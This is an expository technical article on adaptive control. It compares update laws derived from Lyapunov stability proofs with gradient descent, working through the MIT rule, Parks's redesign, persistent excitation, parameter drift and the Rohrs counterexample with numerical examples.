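# Learning rules derived from stability proofs compared with gradient descent

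## What a guarantee about learning can say

A learning rule is a formula that changes a model's adjustable numbers, called weights, in response to data. Researchers in two engineering fields, adaptive control and machine learning, have developed such rules since the late 1950s. Adaptive control deals with machines that must keep working while part of their physics is unknown, such as an aircraft whose handling changes with speed and altitude. Its researchers design the rule so that they can prove the machine will remain stable as it runs. Machine learning deals with models that improve with experience. Its practitioners mostly choose whichever rule trains the most capable model and study its stability afterwards.

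Adaptive control and machine learning both started with gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, cite two early uses published a year apart: Whitaker's work on tuning a controller in real time, and Widrow and Hoff's on training a pattern classifier. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount that Whitaker's rule could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measured error, and that control researchers in the 1960s turned instead to a method developed by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An experimental X-15 aircraft with an early adaptive controller crashed in 1967, and several decades of work on robust adaptive control followed.

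### Learning on the job and learning beforehand

Control engineers call the system they control the "plant". A controller reads the plant's state $x$ (its position and speed, for example) and sends it a command $u$. The engineer specifies a desired motion, and the tracking error $e$ is the difference between the plant's actual state and the desired state. An adaptive controller has weights that change continuously based on $e$, with no separate training phase. Control engineers call the learning rule for these weights an "update law", and a number called the "adaptation gain" sets how fast the weights change.

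In a neural version of this design, such as the one in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), a network estimates whatever the engineer's model of the plant gets wrong. The proof writes that unknown part as

$$\Delta(x,u) = W^{*\top}\mu(x,u) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu$ is a list of functions of the state and the command, $W^*$ denotes the ideal weights, which are the unknown weights that best fit the true dynamics, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains with them. The weight error is the difference between the ideal weights and the current ones. Nobody can measure it on a real plant, but most of the proofs are about it.

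In ordinary neural network training, by contrast, engineers collect a set of examples and define a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples, moves the weights a step downhill, and repeats this many times. If a training run goes wrong, the engineers start another. After training, they freeze the weights and put the network to use.

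The two settings differ most in feedback. In an adaptive controller, the weights determine the command, the command moves the plant, and the plant's new state is the next piece of data. Bad weights can therefore produce extreme data, which can make the weights worse. Gibson and Acharya note that in online regression, where a model learns from a stream of examples, the inputs do not depend on the model's last estimate, so a theorist can reasonably assume that they stay within limits. In adaptive control, this is one of the things the theorist has to prove.

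The purposes differ too. Machine learning is meant to produce trained weights, whereas a controller is meant to keep $e$ small at every moment and gains knowledge of the plant only as a by-product. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that may hold a constant pose perfectly well while learning almost nothing about how its joints affect one another.

### Lyapunov functions

Push a pendulum and let go. Friction drains its energy, so it must eventually come to rest, and one can be sure of this without solving for its motion. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, works the example out. The total energy $E$ of the pendulum changes at the rate

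$$\dot E = -b\,\dot\theta^2 ,$$

where $b$ is the friction and $\dot\theta$ the angular speed. The rate is never positive. It is zero at the end of each swing, but only for an instant, after which the pendulum moves again and loses more energy.

LTH's *Lecture 4 — Lyapunov Stability*, from the engineering faculty of Lund University, credits Lyapunov, whose doctoral thesis on the stability of motion dates from 1892, with making this idea formal. The energy need not be physical. A Lyapunov function $V(x)$ is any smooth function that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else in some region around it, and never rising as the system moves:

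$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ for } x\neq 0,\qquad \dot V(x)\le 0 .$$

If a Lyapunov function $V$ exists, a system that starts close enough to the target stays close. If $\dot V$ is strictly negative away from the target, the system also converges to it, and if $\dot V\le-\alpha V$ for some $\alpha>0$, it converges exponentially fast.

For a controller that learns, the "state" in this definition includes the weights. A typical $V$ measures total error by adding the square of the tracking error $e$ to the square of the weight error. In the simplest cases the designer can arrange that $\dot V = -q e^2$ with $q>0$, which has no weight-error term. Total error therefore never rises, and with a little extra work one can show that $e$ goes to zero, but the weights may settle far from their ideal values. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe this as the usual situation in adaptive control, where quadratic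 Lyapunov functions often guarantee only that $V$ never rises.

Disturbances weaken the conclusion further. Tedrake considers the system $\dot x = -x + x^3 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an unknown disturbance between $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$. If $V=\tfrac12x^2$, then $V$ falls whenever $|x|$ is about 0.82, whatever the disturbance, so a state that starts inside that limit stays inside it. The state need not go to zero, and one that starts well outside the limit can grow without bound. Many theorems about learning controllers similarly show that the error is ultimately bounded, meaning that it enters a region of stated size and remains there.

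### Four promises

Engineers and researchers use the word "guarantee" for at least four different statements about a learning system, and proving one does not prove another.

| Promise | What the proof is about | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded weights | The weights stay in a finite region while the rule runs | Adaptive control |
| Bounded task error | The tracking error goes to zero, or into a region of stated size | Adaptive control |
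| Stationary training loss | The weights approach a point where the loss has no slope | Optimisation theory in machine learning |
| Verified network | The finished network, with frozen weights, has a property on every input in a set | Formal verification after training |

A guarantee that the weights stay bounded is the weakest of these, because a rule that never moved the weights would satisfy it without learning anything. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) shows how different this guarantee can be from one of good tracking. With a perfect network and the unmodified update law, the error provably converges. If the network has a persistent approximation error, the same law may let the weights grow without limit. Adding a leak of any positive size, which constantly pulls the weights toward zero, keeps them bounded, but the theorem that proves this does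 not by itself give a figure for how well the platform follows its commands.

Good performance on the task does not imply correct weights either. Gibson and Acharya study linear regression, where a model has to match $y_t=\theta_*^\top x_t$ with unknown $\theta_*$ and bounded inputs. They use gradient descent with a step size that shrinks when the input is large. Taking the squared weight error as the Lyapunov function, they prove that it never rises and that the prediction error goes to zero. But suppose the true weights are 3 and 1 and every input is $(1,1)$. Starting from zero, the rule settles on the weights 2 and 2, which predict every output perfectly. If the input $(1,0)$ then arrives, the model predicts 2 when the right answer is 3. Ruling this out requires persistent excitation, the condition that the data keep varying in every direction needed to identify the weights. Gaudio, Gibson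 and colleagues (2019) observe in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* that many adaptive controllers track successfully without the weights ever converging to the true ones.

SGD provably approaches a stationary point of the training loss under conditions on the loss and the step sizes. That point may be a poor one, and the guarantee covers only the examples in the training set, not new inputs or a plant that reacts to the network's output.

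Verification applies to a network after training, when its weights are fixed. A verifier might prove, for instance, that a network steering an aircraft never commands more than some maximum rudder angle for any state within the flight envelope. Such a guarantee is compatible with any training method, but it no longer applies once the weights change. It is also hard to obtain. Tedrake asks how one would check that $\dot V$ is negative at every state when $\dot V$ is a complicated nonlinear function of many variables. Testing many points leaves the states between them unchecked.

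### Four questions for any guarantee

A reader can largely judge a claim that a learning rule is provably safe by asking four questions: which quantity does the theorem bound, under which assumptions does it hold, how tight is the bound, and can anyone check the assumptions? Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, proves a theorem about a family of rules that learn a plant's unknown dynamics from streaming data. It is a good example because its assumptions and constants are unusually explicit.

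Patil proves that the weight error is ultimately bounded, but a user would probably care more about whether the learned model predicts the plant. In one simulated test, where the plant was itself a small network with known weights, the normalised error of the learned dynamics ended below 1% even though the weight error under one of the certified rules fell only to about 80% of its initial size.

The same question matters for regret, the standard measure in online learning. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight. If a learner has a regret of 100 after 10,000 steps and the best fixed weights have no loss, its average excess loss is 0.01 per step. This low average could come from 9,999 steps with no loss and one step with a loss of 100, which on an aircraft could mean a crash.

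Patil assumes that a separate stabilising input keeps the plant's state within limits, which is standard for the problem of learning a model. The theorem therefore covers the learning but not the safety of the plant, so it does not prove that a controller is safe. Classical adaptive controllers do come with proofs about the plant, but Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that these proofs depend on prior information, such as the order of the plant's equations and the sign of its response to a command. The standard regret theorem for gradient descent assumes a bounded set of weights and bounded gradients, whereas the regression proof above derives the bound on the weights.

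Bounds in this field are often loose. Patil checked one of the error terms in the proof at one moment of a simulation and found a value of 0.42 against a bound of 5.2, a factor of twelve. The final bound can be looser still. The rule includes a projection, which stops the weights from leaving an allowed set, and this alone limits the weight error to roughly twice the radius of the set. When the data are not exciting, the theorem's bound on the final weight error always exceeds twice the radius, and it exceeds six times the radius with the gain limits of 0.5 and 10 from Patil's small test systems. The Lyapunov bound then adds nothing to what the projection already guarantees. Patil acknowledges that without excitation no rule can locate the ideal weights more closely than the allowed set does. The bound does shrink when the data are exciting.

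In practice, the weakest part of a claim of provable safety is whether its assumptions can be checked. The size of the approximation error, for example, depends on the true dynamics, which are assumed to be unknown. Some conditions can be tested. Patil tried the projection inequality on 20,000 random draws and found no violations, and *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) describes tests on stored inputs that show whether the data vary in enough directions, although these tests cover only one component of the condition that the proof requires. Designers set aside other conditions that they could check. Patil tuned the gains for performance, and the simulated systems remained stable with gains well below the thresholds in the theorems. This is encouraging experimental evidence about the rule, but a system is certified only if the proof's conditions hold for it as it is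 actually run.

### Proof first or performance first

The case for starting from the proof is strongest where a failure during learning would do serious damage, as it would in an aircraft. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that most adaptive-control solutions work from arbitrary starting conditions, in real time, and without any training, exploration or simulation beforehand. They also warn that even if a neural controller performs well after extensive training, the closed loop is prone to sudden bursts of large error when the plant changes in a way that nobody anticipated. In 2021 they called a full analysis of that situation an open problem. The drawback of the proof-based tradition is that it puts optimal performance last, after stability and accurate learning. *Physical AI* warns that excessive caution is itself a hazard if a vehicle cannot manoeuvre fast enough to avoid a collision.

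Machine learning practitioners have good reasons for the opposite order. Gaudio and colleagues note that offline training allows many iterations on a computer without the financial cost of a physical failure, so a rule that sometimes fails is acceptable. Practitioners can even use random restarts or added noise to push a model into regions of large error, because they want the best weights and don't need a smooth path to them. Most of these models' tasks, such as recognising images or writing text, involve no plant with partly known equations and no desired trajectory, so the adaptive-control theorems do not apply. Scale is another reason, since the networks in Patil's main benchmark had between 73 and 162 weights and large language models have billions. Freezing the weights also allows other safeguards. Engineers can test the finished network for as long as they like, or let it act only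 inside a region where they trust it and hand over to a simple, robust controller outside. *Physical AI* recommends the second arrangement because the safety argument then depends on the backup controller and not on how the network learned.

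## Deriving an update law from a Lyapunov function

The simplest plant that shows the method has one state $x$, one command $u$ and one unknown constant $\theta^*$:

$$\dot x=\theta^* x+u .$$

If $\theta^*$ is positive and the command is zero, $x$ grows exponentially. The designer wants $x$ to follow a desired motion $x_d$. This would be easy with $\theta^*$ known: the command $\dot x_d-ke-\theta^*x$, with $k>0$, cancels the growing term and leaves $\dot e=-ke$, so the tracking error decays at the rate $k$. Since the designer does not know $\theta^*$, the controller uses an estimate $\hat\theta$ in its place:

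$$u=\dot x_d-ke-\hat\theta x .$$

Control theorists call this substitution certainty equivalence, and Annaswamy and Fradkov write that it underlies all adaptive control. The estimate $\hat\theta$ is the controller's only weight, and the weight error is $\tilde\theta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$. Putting the command into the plant equation gives

$$\dot e=-ke-\tilde\theta x .$$

So far there is no learning rule. To find one, the designer writes down a measure of total error, with an adaptation gain $\gamma>0$, and differentiates it:

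$$V=\frac{e^2}{2}+\frac{\tilde\theta^2}{2\gamma},\qquad \dot V=-ke^2+\tilde\theta\left(\frac{\dot{\hat\theta}}{\gamma}-xe\right).$$

The first term of $\dot V$ is never positive. The second could have either sign, and nobody can compute it, because it contains the unknown $\tilde\theta$. But $\tilde\theta$ multiplies a bracket that contains only things the controller can measure or choose. If the bracket is zero, the whole term disappears, whatever $\tilde\theta$ happens to be. That requires

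$$\dot{\hat\theta}=\gamma xe,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \dot V=-ke^2 .$$

The update law is the formula that makes the bracket vanish. This requires $\theta^*$ to enter the plant equation linearly. Annaswamy and Fradkov show that when the unknown number is inside a nonlinear function, as the hidden weights of a neural network are, no update law makes the corresponding bracket vanish.

### What the proof gives in numbers

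Take $\theta^*=2$, $k=3$ and $\gamma=5$, and start with $\hat\theta=0$ and $e=1$. The weight error is then $-2$, and $V(0)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{4}{10}=0.9$. Since $V$ never rises, neither of its two parts can ever exceed 0.9, so

$$|e|\le\sqrt{1.8}\approx1.34,\qquad |\tilde\theta|\le\sqrt{9}=3 .$$

Integrating $\dot V=-3e^2$ gives a third bound. $V$ starts at 0.9 and cannot fall below zero, so the integral of $e^2$ over all future time is at most $0.9/3=0.3$.

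These bounds hold for any smooth desired motion, and the designer needs only a limit on the size of $\theta^*$ to compute them. A higher gain $\gamma$ tightens the bound on the tracking error $|e|$ but loosens the bound on the weight error. For example, raising $\gamma$ from 5 to 50 lowers the bound on $|e|$ from 1.34 to 1.04 and raises the bound on the weight error from 3 to about 7.3.

The proof assumes that the plant equation is exact. A disturbance $d$ on the plant would add a term $ed$ to $\dot V$, which can be positive. Designers then need extra terms in the update law, such as leaks. The proof also assumes that the weight changes continuously rather than in the discrete steps of a computer.

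### Why the tracking error goes to zero

A finite integral of $e^2$ does not by itself mean that $e$ goes to zero. A function can keep spiking to the same height forever and still have a finite integral if the spikes get narrower fast enough. Barbalat's lemma, in its usual form, states that a function with a finite integral over all future time goes to zero if it is also uniformly continuous (roughly, it cannot change arbitrarily fast, which rules out such spikes). *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a lecture course by a Boeing engineer, lists the lemma next to Lyapunov's direct method in the theory that students review before they design a controller.

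In the example, suppose that $x_d$ stays between $-1$ and 1. Then $|x|$ is at most 2.34, and the equation for $\dot e$ limits how fast $e$ can change to about 11 units per second. An excursion of $e$ from zero to 0.5 and back therefore lasts long enough to add at least 0.0075 to the integral of $e^2$. The integral never exceeds 0.3, so there are fewer than forty such excursions, however long the controller runs. The same reasoning applies to excursions of any other height, so $e$ goes to zero.

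Neither the lemma nor the bound on the integral sets a time by which the error will be small. The forty excursions could in principle be years apart.

### Why the weight may stop in the wrong place

This argument does not cover the weight error, which is absent from $\dot V$. Suppose the task is simply to bring $x$ to zero and hold it there, so that $x_d=0$ and $e=x$. With the numbers above, the equations become

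$$\dot x=-(3+\tilde\theta)x,\qquad \dot{\tilde\theta}=5x^2 ,$$

and differentiation confirms that $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac1{10}(3+\tilde\theta)^2$ stays constant at its initial value of 0.6. By the time $x$ has reached zero, $(3+\tilde\theta)^2$ must equal 6. The estimate therefore settles at about 1.45, although the true value is 2. Control is perfectly good in the meantime. The error falls steadily from 1 to zero, and the integral of $e^2$ comes to 0.29, just under the bound of 0.3. The weight stops moving because its update is proportional to $x$ and to $e$, and both have vanished.

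If the task is instead to hold $x$ at 1, the weight converges, because a wrong weight would multiply a nonzero $x$ and produce an error, which would move the weight again. Near convergence, the weight error halves about every 0.46 seconds. At $x_d=0.1$ the weight also converges, but its error takes about 41 seconds to halve, because the plant's motion carries much less information about $\theta^*$.

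Persistent excitation makes this precise. Let $\phi$ be the list of signals that multiply the unknown weights (in this example, only $x$). Annaswamy and Fradkov give the standard definition: $\phi$ is persistently exciting if there are a window length $T>0$ and a level $\alpha>0$ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T}\phi(\tau)\phi^\top(\tau)\,d\tau\ \ge\ \alpha I\qquad\text{for every } t .$$

The signals must have a total strength of at least $\alpha$ in every direction within every window of length $T$. At any instant $\phi$ points in only one direction, so if the controller has several weights, $\phi$ must change direction within the window to cover the others. When $x$ goes to zero, the total strength in later windows falls below any fixed $\alpha$, and the condition fails.

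The more weights a controller has, the more varied the command must be for them all to converge to their correct values. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Adaptive Control*, consider a first-order plant $\dot y=-ay+bu$ with $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, and a controller $u=\theta_1u_c-\theta_2y$ that should make $y$ respond to the command $u_c$ like a faster system. The correct weights are $\theta_1=4$ and $\theta_2=2$. Under a constant command, however, any pair with $\theta_1-\theta_2=2$ tracks perfectly in the steady state, so weights of 3 and 1 would do as well. Bernhardsson and Åström note that a step is enough to determine one parameter and a sine wave is enough for two. More generally, Boyd and Sastry (1986) prove in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* that the weights converge to their correct values if the command contains enough frequencies,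 and otherwise converge to a subspace that the command's spectrum determines.

In the example where the weight stopped at 1.45, $V$ has fallen to 0.03, so if $x_d$ later moves smoothly away from zero, the remaining weight error can cause a tracking error of at most 0.25. The proof covers this new task without retraining. A designer who wants the true weight has to disturb the plant on purpose. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that the control theorist Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960. A good controller must both probe the plant to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it stable, and too much of either interferes with the other.

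### The MIT rule

Whitaker's gradient rule of 1958 started from a simpler idea. A reference model computes how the plant ought to respond to a command, $e$ is the difference between the plant's output and the model's, and each weight descends the slope of the squared error:

$$\dot\theta=-\gamma\,e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}.$$

Engineers came to call this the MIT rule. Bernhardsson and Åström apply it and the Lyapunov method to the same first-order plant and get almost identical update laws. The Lyapunov law is $\dot\theta_1=-\gamma u_ce$ and $\dot\theta_2=\gamma ye$. The MIT rule gives the same two products, except that $u_c$ and $y$ first pass through a filter that smooths and delays them. The filter comes from the derivative $\partial e/\partial\theta$, which describes how a change in the weight would propagate through the plant over time. The filter's exact form depends on the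 unknown plant, so the designer has to approximate it.

On a slightly more complicated plant, the MIT rule can fail. Consider a plant with the transfer function $1/(s^2+s+1)$, where $s$ stands for differentiation, so that the output $y$ obeys $\ddot y+\dot y+y=\text{input}$. This describes a mass on a damped spring, for example. The controller multiplies a command $r$ by one adjustable gain $\theta$ and sends the product to the plant. The reference model is the same system with the correct gain $\theta^*=1$. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

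$$\ddot e+\dot e+e=\tilde\theta\,r .$$

Now hold $r$ constant. The derivative $\partial e/\partial\theta$ is the plant's response to $r$, which settles at $r$ itself, so the MIT rule becomes $\dot\theta=-\gamma re$. Differentiating the error equation once and substituting the rule leaves $\dddot e+\ddot e+\dot e+\gamma r^2e=0$, whose characteristic equation is

$$s^3+s^2+s+\gamma r^2=0 .$$

The error dies out only if all three roots have negative real parts. The borderline case is a root $s=i\omega$, an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting it into the equation gives $\omega=1$ from the imaginary part and $\gamma r^2=1$ from the real part. The system is stable if $\gamma r^2$ is below 1 and unstable if it is above.

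With $\gamma=0.1$, a command of $r=3$ gives $\gamma r^2=0.9$, and the oscillation in the error halves about every 26 seconds. A command of $r=3.5$ gives $\gamma r^2=1.225$, and the oscillation doubles about every 14 seconds. Testing was a poor substitute for analysis here, because an engineer could tune this controller with commands up to 3, see it settle every time, and then lose control of the plant with a command a sixth larger. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, puts the "unpredictable failure of the MIT rule" first in a list of reasons why practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control.

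The cause is the delay between a change in $\theta$ and the plant's response. The derivation of the MIT rule treats the weight as constant when computing $\partial e/\partial\theta$, but the weight is moving, and by the time the error has fallen to zero, the weight has overshot. With a small gain and a small command, the weight moves slowly enough for this not to matter.

A designer can fix this example without Lyapunov's method by normalising the gain (dividing it by $1+r^2$). The product $\gamma r^2$ then becomes $\gamma r^2/(1+r^2)$, which is always less than $\gamma$, so any $\gamma$ up to 1 is stable for every constant command. Normalisation is a standard refinement, and Bernhardsson and Åström include it in their list. But the limit of 1 is specific to this plant, and the calculation does not cover a command that changes.

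### Parks's redesign

Patrick Parks of the University of Southampton proposed the alternative in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems* (1966). He noted that the MIT rule was popular because it was ready-made, but that only a heuristic argument supported it and even quite simple systems could become unstable for some inputs. He then used Lyapunov's method to redesign adaptive loops that other engineers had built with the MIT rule. His paper extended work that Butchart and Shackcloth had presented in September 1965. In *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design* (1972), a report for NASA, Lindorff and Carroll also credit Rang with an earlier contribution to the approach.

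For the mass-and-spring plant, the redesign proceeds as in the scalar example. The state of the error now consists of $e$ and $\dot e$, so $V$ needs terms in both:

$$V=\tfrac34e^2+\tfrac12e\dot e+\tfrac12\dot e^2+\frac{\tilde\theta^2}{2\gamma}.$$

This is positive unless everything in it is zero. Differentiating it and using the error equation gives

$$\dot V=-\tfrac12\left(e^2+\dot e^2\right)+\tilde\theta\left(\frac{\dot\theta}{\gamma}+r\left(0.5e+\dot e\right)\right).$$

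As before, the update law is whatever makes the bracket vanish:

$$\dot\theta=-\gamma r\,(0.5e+\dot e).$$

This derivation does not limit $\gamma$ or require $r$ to be constant. For a constant $r$, the characteristic equation is now $s^3+s^2+(1+\gamma r^2)s+0.5\gamma r^2=0$. Its roots have negative real parts for every positive $\gamma r^2$, which is consistent with the derivation.

The drawback is that the controller has to measure $\dot e$. If the plant has no speed sensor, the controller must differentiate a position signal, which magnifies noise. For example, a ripple of amplitude 0.01 at 100 radians per second becomes a ripple of amplitude 1. Lindorff and Carroll identify this as the main practical obstacle to the basic Lyapunov law, which needs every component of the error. One scheme they describe needs $n-m-1$ derivatives of the output error for a plant with $n$ poles and $m$ zeros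 (roughly, the orders of the two sides of its differential equation).

Proving stability for every gain also does not guarantee good damping. Lindorff and Carroll note that a system of this kind cannot become unstable, but that large commands make it less well damped. In the example, when $\gamma r^2=10$, the error oscillates with a period of about 1.9 seconds, and its amplitude takes 2.6 seconds to halve. When $\gamma r^2=100$, the period is only 0.63 seconds, but the amplitude still takes about 2.8 seconds to halve, so the plant oscillates more than four times in that interval. To restore the damping, Lindorff and Carroll report adding to the learned gain a second term proportional to the present value of $-r(0.5e+\dot e)$, which makes $\dot V$ more negative as $r$ grows.

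### When the error alone is enough

Parks also found that the controller can sometimes do without the derivative. In schemes that adapt only a gain, the error $e$ suffices if the plant's transfer function is "positive real". Later proofs require it to be strictly positive real, a slightly stronger condition. A stable system is strictly positive real if its response to a sine wave is less than a quarter of a cycle out of step with the input at every frequency. (The formal definition also restricts what happens as the frequency goes to infinity.) When the two signals are that close in phase, the measured error has, on average, the same sign as the mistake causing it, so an update proportional to the error moves the weight in the right direction. The proof uses a lemma due to Yakubovich and Kalman, which shows that such a system has a Lyapunov function whose unwanted term depends only on the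 measured error and not on its derivatives.

A first-order plant such as $1/(s+1)$ satisfies the condition, which is why the scalar controller needed only $e$. The plant $1/(s^2+s+1)$ fails it because its output lags by exactly 90 degrees at $\omega=1$, the frequency at which the MIT rule's oscillation neither grows nor shrinks, and by more at higher frequencies. Replacing $e$ with $0.5e+\dot e$ reduces the lag at $\omega=1$ to about 27 degrees and keeps it below 90 degrees at every frequency.

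The designer has to know something about the plant to choose that combination. If the spring's damping were 0.2 instead of 1, the coefficient of 0.5 would be too large, and the redesigned law would become unstable for large enough $\gamma r^2$. The table shows where each law is stable when the command is constant.

| Plant | $\dot\theta=-\gamma re$ | $\dot\theta=-\gamma r(0.5e+\dot e)$ |
|---|---|---|
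| $1/(s+1)$ | Always | Always |
| $1/(s^2+s+1)$ | $\gamma r^2<1$ | Always |
| $1/(s^2+0.2s+1)$ | $\gamma r^2<0.2$ | $\gamma r^2<0.67$ |

Annaswamy and Fradkov list the corresponding assumptions for linear plants in general. If only the output is available, the simple law requires the plant to have stable zeros and exactly one more pole than zeros. The designer must also know the sign of the plant's response to a command, because the wrong sign would make every update go in the wrong direction.

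Control theorists later found ways to handle plants with larger lags without differentiating the error. One of them, the augmented error, deals directly with the flaw in the MIT rule. Write $G[\,\cdot\,]$ for the response of the reference dynamics to a signal. The controller computes

$$\epsilon=e+\theta\,G[r]-G[\theta r]$$

and updates the weight using $\epsilon$ in place of $e$, with a normalised gain. The correction $\theta G[r]-G[\theta r]$ is zero if $\theta$ is constant, so it accounts for exactly the motion of the weight that the MIT rule ignores. What remains is $\epsilon=\tilde\theta\,G[r]$, an ordinary regression problem with no lag between the weight and the error. The controller now has to simulate $G$ as it runs, and the proof that the whole loop remains stable is considerably longer.

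### The same formula with and without a guarantee

It would be easy to conclude that gradient descent is the unsafe method and Lyapunov's the safe one. Gaudio and colleagues show that the distinction lies elsewhere. They compare two ways in which a weight error can produce a measured error. In regression the link is direct, $e=\tilde\theta^\top\phi$, and gradient descent on $\tfrac12e^2$ gives

$$\dot\theta=-\gamma\phi e .$$

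In a control loop, the product $\tilde\theta^\top\phi$ passes through some dynamics before anyone can measure it. If those dynamics are strictly positive real, the Lyapunov derivation gives the same law, $\dot\theta=-\gamma\phi e$.

The first column of the table shows that the law $\dot\theta=-\gamma re$ is stable at every gain on the first plant but unstable above a modest gain on the others. The stability guarantee comes from a proof that relies on the structure of a particular loop, so an engineer who applies a certified update law to a different plant has to redo the proof.

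One can even describe every law in this section as gradient descent, provided that one is free to choose the loss. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the loss that corresponds to the Lyapunov law when the controller can measure the full state. For the scalar example, it is

$$L=\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{e^2}{2}\right)+ke^2=-\tilde\theta xe ,$$

and its gradient with respect to $\hat\theta$ is $-xe$, so descending it gives back $\dot{\hat\theta}=\gamma xe$. This loss measures how much faster the squared error is growing than it would with the correct weight. It takes the plant's motion into account, whereas the MIT rule's loss, $\tfrac12e^2$, includes only the present error. It is also an odd loss by the standards of machine learning, since it can be negative and nobody can compute its value without knowing $\theta^*$. The controller needs only the gradient, which it can measure.

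This method is still in use. Matsuno and Cheah (2025), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian*, add the squared weight errors of every layer of a deep network to a measure of an industrial robot's position error. They then choose the weight updates so that the unmeasurable terms cancel, up to approximation errors.

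## Keeping the weights bounded under disturbances

The proof for the scalar controller assumed that the plant equation was exact. Suppose now that an unknown disturbance $d$, never larger than 0.3, also pushes on the plant:

$$\dot x=\theta^*x+u+d .$$

With the same command and the same update law, $\dot e=-3e-\tilde\theta x+d$ and

$$\dot V=-3e^2+ed .$$

$V$ must still fall whenever $|e|$ is above 0.1. When $|e|$ is smaller, $V$ may rise, and since the weight error does not appear in $\dot V$, the proof no longer limits how far the weight can drift. Because $V$ cannot fall below zero, the long-run root-mean-square (RMS) value of $e$ is at most 0.1 whatever the weight does, so the tracking error shows little sign of this drift.

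### How the weight drifts

Let the task be to hold $x$ at zero, with a constant disturbance of 0.3. Then $e=x$ and the update law is $\dot{\hat\theta}=5x^2$, so the weight can only increase. The plant settles where the feedback balances the disturbance, at about $x=0.3/(1+\hat\theta)$, and the weight keeps moving:

$$\dot{\hat\theta}\approx\frac{0.45}{(1+\hat\theta)^2}.$$

The true value is 2. With the same starting values as before, the weight passes 9 after about 12 minutes and 19 after about 100 minutes. Over the same time, the error shrinks from 0.12 to 0.015 because a larger weight strengthens the feedback.

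This drift would do no harm on the idealised plant. But if the actuator follows its command through two lags of 0.05 seconds each, which the designer left out of the model, the loop becomes unstable once $\hat\theta$ exceeds about 29. The weight reaches that value in just under six hours, when the error is about 0.01, its smallest value so far. With a disturbance a tenth as large, it would take a hundred times as long, about 24 days, because the speed of the drift depends on the square of $d$.

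In the four-weight controller simulated in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), the basic law also regulated the plant very well under a persistent disturbance while the weights grew without bound. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) still describes parameter drift as a well-known practical limitation of adaptive control.

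A more demanding task prevents the drift. If the controller has to hold $x$ at 1, the weight stops at 2.3, where the excess of 0.3 cancels the disturbance and the error is zero. In general the excess is $0.3/x_d$, so it is 3 when $x_d=0.1$ and 30 when $x_d=0.01$, which is more than the actuator can tolerate. Annaswamy and Fradkov state the general principle that persistent excitation makes the basic law robust if the excitation is strong enough relative to the disturbance. But the designer often has little control over the commands the controller will receive.

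### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980 control theorists had proved global stability for several adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested such controllers on a plant that broke one of the proofs' assumptions:

$$y=\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,[u].$$

The controller's designer knows only the first factor. The second has no effect on slow signals, and its transients die out about fifteen times faster than those of the first. Almost any real machine has neglected dynamics of this kind. The reference model is $3/(s+3)$, and the controller is $u=k_yy+k_rr$, where $r$ is the command. The basic law adjusts both weights, starting from $k_y=-0.65$ and $k_r=1.14$, which give a stable loop.

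The neglected factor adds lag, and at 16.1 radians per second the plant's output is 180 degrees behind its input. This violates the strictly positive real condition, which requires a lag of less than 90 degrees. With frozen weights, the loop would remain stable until $k_y$ fell below about $-17$.

| Command $r$ | Disturbance on the output | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin16.1t$ | None | Oscillation and weights grew together until the loop became unstable, within about 20 seconds |
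| $0.3+2\sin8t$ | None | The loop remained stable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin16.1t$ | Unstable in about a minute |
| 2 | $0.5\sin8t$ | The output seemed to settle, but $k_y$ drifted for several hundred seconds until the loop became unstable |
| 0 | 3 | The same, after roughly a thousand seconds |

Both kinds of failure start in the update law, which integrates the product of the error and a measured signal. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a constant part, whose integral grows steadily. At 16.1 radians per second, feedback through the loop also reinforces the oscillation, and control fails while the weights are still at values that would be safe if they were frozen. At 8 radians per second, feedback does not reinforce the oscillation, and the weight drifts to its limit. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the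 square of the disturbance left in the output, the same rule as in the scalar example.

They concluded in 1983 that these algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. The journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) was milder, recommending them only where a "safety net", such as a switch to a known stable backup controller, could guarantee stability.

In a commentary that the journal printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström blamed the constant commands, which cannot determine two weights, so the weights could drift. A strong enough low-frequency sine wave would remove the problem. If such a command couldn't be guaranteed, he suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it was poor, either adding a test signal or switching off the adaptation. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data".

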